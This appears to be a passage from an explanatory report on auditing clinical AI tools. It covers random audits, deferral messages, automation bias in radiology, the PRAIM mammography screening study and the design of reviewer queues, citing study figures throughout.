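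When a tool is new, a hospital should put a larger share of its checks into the random audit, because nobody yet knows whether the tool's uncertainty score finds errors there. The same applies after a change of scanner, software or patients. The work on robust sampling supports this, since its method moves toward uniform sampling when the uncertainty scores are less reliable. But it is designed only to make an estimate precise, so it can't determine how many checks should go to finding and correcting errors. If the audit shows that the queue catches most of the serious errors, the hospital can move checks from the audit to the queue. It should never drop the audit entirely, because it then couldn't tell when the score stopped working.

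Staff can also check more of the answers where an error would do more harm. If a missed bleed is much worse than a false alarm, they might take 250 of the 300 random checks from the "no bleed" answers and 50 from the "bleed" answers, then weight each group to account for its sampling rate.

A small department can build up an audit over time. Ten random checks a week add up to 520 in a year, and if none of them finds an error, the upper bound on the error rate is about 0.6%. That bound applies to the average rate over the whole year, and a fault that lasted one month would affect only about 43 of the checks. If the usual error rate was 2% and the fault raised it to 10%, those 43 checks would contain about 4 errors instead of 1, which staff would probably notice. If the fault raised it to only 4%, they would find about 2, which could easily be chance.

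## How clinicians act on flagged and unflagged cases

A review queue prevents harm only if the person who opens a doubtful case corrects the error. Many tests of deferral, including those of CoDoC and the ovarian-tumour model, used doctors' past readings and so assumed that doctors would read a case the same way after an AI passed it to them.

Reviewers might look harder at flagged cases and pay less attention to unflagged ones because they seem safe. If most flags turn out to be false alarms, reviewers might start to ignore them.

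### Telling people that the AI deferred

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested how the wording of a deferral affects accuracy. They asked 198 people recruited online to judge whether each of 80 photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti showed an animal. An AI had deferred on all 80. Depending on the photograph, the screen displayed the AI's answer, a notice that it had deferred, both or neither. The AI's answer was right for half of the photographs.

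| What the screen displayed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only that the AI had deferred | 61.9% |
| That the AI had deferred, and its answer | About 59% |
| Nothing about the AI | 58.4% |
| Only the AI's answer | About 57% |

The deferral message alone raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points. Bondi and colleagues think people expected a difficult photograph and concentrated harder, but did not test this.

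The AI's answer lowered accuracy because people and the AI tended to do poorly on the same photographs. When the AI was right, most people already agreed with it, so seeing its answer without a deferral message raised their accuracy by only 5.1 points. When it was wrong, its answer lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points to 41.9%, which is worse than guessing. If both effects stayed the same, showing the answer would help only when the AI was right on more than about 63% of deferred cases.

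Two wildlife experts who took the same test also did better with the deferral message. Even so, Bondi and colleagues don't expect the same pattern in every task or at every level of expertise.

An experiment with clinicians supports this caution. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians nine cases each, based on real hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease can cause this condition alone or together, so clinicians had to make three treatment decisions for each patient.

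Every clinician treated the first three patients without AI. For the other six, an AI rated how likely each of the three conditions was. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every rating. For the other 134, they hid all the wrong ratings and a few right ones and showed "the model defers to you" instead. They used the known diagnoses to decide which ratings to hide, so the experiment tests how clinicians react to a deferral but not how well an uncertainty score chooses the cases.

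The table covers only the decisions for which the researchers had marked the AI's rating for hiding. About 89% of those ratings were wrong.

| | No AI | Rating shown | Rating hidden, with deferral message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated when the condition was absent | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Not treated when the condition was present | 31% | 41% | 42% |

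Replacing the mostly wrong ratings with a deferral message prevented the extra unnecessary treatment, but clinicians who saw the message still left conditions untreated about as often as those who saw the ratings. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, or that the conditions with visible ratings came to mind more easily.

Clearer wording may not solve this, because everyone in the deferral group had to confirm beforehand that a deferral did not indicate whether the condition was present. They also had to estimate the likelihood of each of the three conditions before choosing treatments, so a form that requires an answer for every finding may not be enough either. Missed treatment rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a clinical decision-support tool and by only 2 points among those who had. Practice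 with such tools may help, but the experienced group also included more physicians and older clinicians.

The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain part of the change from that baseline. It can't explain why accuracy was 5 points higher with deferral, because that comparison was between the two randomised groups.

The two experiments also presented deferrals differently. The wildlife AI had only one answer to show or withhold, while the clinicians saw some ratings for a patient and not others. A radiologist using a chest X-ray tool that reports 12 findings and defers on two would be in the same position as the clinicians.

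### Automation bias and unmarked cases

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation even when other information contradicts it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

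| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The mammograms with wrong AI suggestions may have been harder to rate, which could explain some of this difference. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers did not compare these results with readings made without AI, so they can't rule out this explanation. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, also cautions against applying the figures directly to practice because the AI was simulated.

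In a small test on brain scans, experience protected readers more fully against the AI's errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 scans with and without AI marks. On scans where the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks, but only 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the marks.

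An AI tool's failure to mark a cancer can also mislead readers. In 2026, Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues had 10 readers examine 60 mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial tool that marks suspicious areas. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the tool missed 14 of the cancers. For those cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

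Eye-tracking showed that the readers also looked at these cancer cases slightly less intently. They made 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47, and each fixation was about 4% shorter. These changes are small compared with the drop in sensitivity, so readers may have looked at some of the cancers and dismissed them.

The readers may also have become more reluctant to recall anyone when they used the AI. For healthy women whose mammograms the AI had marked as suspicious, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%, meaning they recalled fewer of these women despite the marks. A general shift toward fewer recalls would also explain some of the missed cancers.

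If radiologists read every scan, reading unflagged scans less carefully could outweigh the benefit of the flags. Suppose a tool makes 430 errors in a month, 250 on flagged scans and 180 on unflagged ones. If the absence of a flag lowers the share of errors that radiologists catch on unflagged scans from 71% to 39%, they miss 58 more errors. To make up for this, the flags would have to raise the share caught on flagged scans by 23 points, for example from 71% to 94%. The loss in practice may be much smaller, because these percentages come from a small test in which most of the mammograms showed cancer. But a hospital that measured only flagged cases would not detect this loss.

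### Three-zone guidance for mammograms

One proposed remedy is to tell radiologists when they can rely on the AI. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a system that researchers presented at the 2026 Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) conference. It puts each mammogram in one of three zones. The AI's positive answers are reliable in the "rule-in" zone, and its negative answers are reliable in the "rule-out" zone. In the uncertain zone, radiologists should use their own judgment.

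Sensitivity with the three zones was 93% in the article's summary and 95% in its main text, compared with 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without assistance. The negative predictive value, the share of negative readings that are correct, was 94.6% with the three zones, 71.1% with standard AI and 66.4% without assistance. Specificity did not differ significantly. If it was about the same in all three conditions, these predictive values fit 95% sensitivity better than 93%.

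Cancer was also far more common in the test than in ordinary screening, judging by the predictive values. About a third of the unassisted negative readings were wrong, which could not happen in a programme where roughly 6 women in 1,000 have cancer. Readers who expect many cancers may react differently to a "rule-out" label than readers who see almost none.

The article omits the number of readers and mammograms, so it is hard to judge how precise the results are. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, called for larger reader studies and for validation in diverse screening populations. Those studies should report separately on cancers that the system wrongly places in the "rule-out" zone, because that label gives radiologists an explicit reason to trust the system when it is confidently wrong.

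### Alerts and "normal" tags in German breast screening

PRAIM is a much larger study of how radiologists use such marks in practice. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms, and any that either found suspicious went to a consensus conference. The research team included staff of Vara, the company that makes the AI.

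The AI scored each exam by how suspicious it looked. It tagged the least suspicious exams, about 57% of the total, as "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it could raise an alert called the safety net, but only after a radiologist had read the exam as unsuspicious. The radiologist then saw the suspicious area and could change the reading or reject the alert. The AI did not mark the exams in between.

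The AI sorted exams by predicted cancer risk, not by a separate uncertainty score. An uncertainty-ranked queue would send reviewers the exams in the middle of the risk range, where the AI's predictions are least certain. The safety net is closer to the machine that rescreened Pap slides, because it flags exams that a person read as "normal" when that reading is probably wrong.

After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

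The adjustment matters because radiologists could see the AI's "normal" tags before choosing whether to use it for each exam. Some read the tagged exams in the AI software and then switched to their usual software for the rest. This left more of the suspicious exams in the comparison group, so Eisemann and colleagues had to change their planned analysis. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000. The new analysis accounts for which radiologists read each exam and whether the AI tagged it as normal, but can't guarantee the balance that randomisation would have given.

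Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw (48%), which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues state that these cancers would have been missed without the alerts, although the second radiologist might have caught some of them.

About one in 11 PRAIM alerts led to a cancer diagnosis, close to the yield of the broad rule for monitoring the brain-bleed tool among outpatients. But PRAIM's radiologists saw alerts on fewer than 1% of exams, while the broad rule would flag about 45% of scans. Radiologists might pay less attention to each flag if nearly every other scan had one. Neither PRAIM nor the reader experiments varied the number of flags while keeping their accuracy the same, so they can't show how many flags it takes before people start ignoring them.

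The evidence on the "normal" tags is less clear. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged exams and 30 seconds on unmarked ones. The tags may have made them hurry, or the tagged exams may have been easier. Reading times from the comparison group would have helped to separate these explanations, but Eisemann and colleagues couldn't measure them.

Detection rates give some reason for concern that radiologists may miss more cancers when they see the AI's "normal" tag. Among exams that the AI scored as normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 women in the AI group (1.3 per 10,000) and 25 in 107,164 women in the comparison group (2.3 per 10,000), where they did not see the tags. Chance or the radiologists' choice of software could explain the gap. Radiologists sent about 5% of these exams to a consensus conference in both groups, so seeing the tags had not stopped them from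 questioning the AI's "normal" answers.

Only cancers diagnosed later can show how many cancers the radiologists missed on tagged exams, or how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct. Follow-up is also needed to find out whether the extra cancers needed treatment. Detection of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early non-invasive form, rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, and some of these tumours would never have caused harm. Eisemann and colleagues planned to examine these questions after two to three years of follow-up, a period that ended in February 2026 for the last women screened.

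### Reviewing the uncertain parts of a sleep recording

A reviewer sometimes needs to check only part of a record. Kang, DeYoung and colleagues tried this with overnight sleep recordings in *Statistical uncertainty quantification to augment clinical decision support* (2021). Technicians normally divide a recording into 30-second epochs and label each with one of five stages, such as deep sleep or wakefulness. The researchers' algorithm labeled the epochs from a single brain-wave channel and flagged every epoch with an entropy above 1 bit, the value when the probability is split evenly between two stages.

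A technician then scored the flagged epochs in 20 recordings without seeing the algorithm's answers. The technician had all the recorded channels, including breathing and blood oxygen. On average, the algorithm flagged about 40% of each recording, and the review took 27 minutes.

The researchers used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement with a full manual scoring. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The table gives the averages across the 20 recordings.

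| How the flagged epochs were scored | Average kappa |
|---|---|
| By the algorithm alone | 0.55 |
| By the technician | 0.54 |
| By the technician, only where the difference between stages matters clinically | 0.64 |
| With the reference labels themselves | 0.83 |

The average improvement of 0.28 reported in the abstract matches the last row, where the researchers replaced every flagged epoch with its reference label. The technician's actual review did not improve agreement on average. Agreement rose in 11 recordings, fell in seven and stayed the same in two. In the worst case, it fell from 0.55 to 0.15.

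The uncertainty score worked reasonably well, since the epochs the algorithm misclassified had an average entropy of 1.07 bits, compared with 0.63 for those it classified correctly. But people also disagree about the epochs that confuse the algorithm, especially those between wakefulness and light sleep. The reference labels come from human scoring too, so some of the technician's "errors" may be differences of opinion. Limiting the review to clinically important distinctions helped, but Kang and colleagues added that restriction after the full review had disappointed them, so it needs a test on new recordings.

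RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a strategy by Dutch researchers that relies on the AI's confidence. Applied to more than 40,000 past screening exams, it cut radiologists' workload by 38% without changing the recall or cancer detection rates. Because this was a simulation on past exams, it can't show how radiologists would read if they knew that the AI was handling the easy exams.

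None of these studies is a prospective or randomised trial of uncertainty-ranked review. Jabbour and colleagues randomised clinicians but used known diagnoses to choose which cases to defer. PRAIM was prospective but sorted cases by cancer risk. Kang and colleagues used completed recordings and had no comparison group of reviewers.

### What the reviewer should see

Until such a trial exists, hospitals have to rely on indirect evidence to design the reviewer's screen. They can display each uncertainty score or use the scores only to order the queue. Dratsch suggests in an RSNA article that showing the probability of each output could reduce automation bias. That might make radiologists more sceptical of doubtful outputs, but it would also make confident errors look safe.

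A hospital can reduce this risk by hiding the scores from the radiologist who reads every scan and having a second person review the queue. If one radiologist does both jobs, the flag can appear after the first reading, as PRAIM's alerts did. "Normal" tags that appear in the worklist before anyone opens the scan don't offer that protection.

Hospitals also have to decide whether reviewers should see the AI's answer. The wildlife experiment suggests hiding it, at least when the AI is right on only about half of the cases in the queue. A reading made without seeing the AI's answer is also more useful as a reference label. But a reviewer who never sees the answer can't benefit when the AI has found something subtle. The reviewer could record a reading first and then see the AI's answer, with someone else settling disagreements. Konuk and colleagues simulated a similar arrangement, in which an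 expert decided whenever the AI abstained or disagreed with a less experienced doctor. They compared it with a system where the AI read first and passed uncertain cases to one doctor, and found that its results depended less on the choice of model and the share of cases the AI handled.

Hiding the AI's answer is difficult when a queue contains only one kind of output. Under the assumptions used earlier for head scans, only "no bleed" answers were worth checking. A radiologist who knew this would know the AI's answer for every scan in the queue. Adding randomly chosen scans, including some that the AI called "bleed", would make the answer harder to guess.

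Mixing random cases into the queue without marking them also makes the random audit less biased. If reviewers know which cases came from the audit, they may read them less carefully than the flagged ones. Suppose an audit of 300 of the 9,000 unflagged outputs contains 8 errors, but reviewers notice only 6. The hospital would then estimate that the unflagged outputs contain 180 errors instead of 240. Reviewers can still overlook errors when the cases are unmarked, but they have no reason to read the audit cases less carefully.

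The mixture has drawbacks. Adding those 300 cases to 1,000 flagged ones, of which 250 are wrong, would lower the share of errors in the queue from one in four to about one in five, which might make reviewers less alert. Reviewers would also lose any benefit of knowing that a case is doubtful, which was 3.5 points in the wildlife experiment. The hospital may prefer to keep the flag visible when a patient is waiting for treatment, and use the unmarked mixture for last month's scans.
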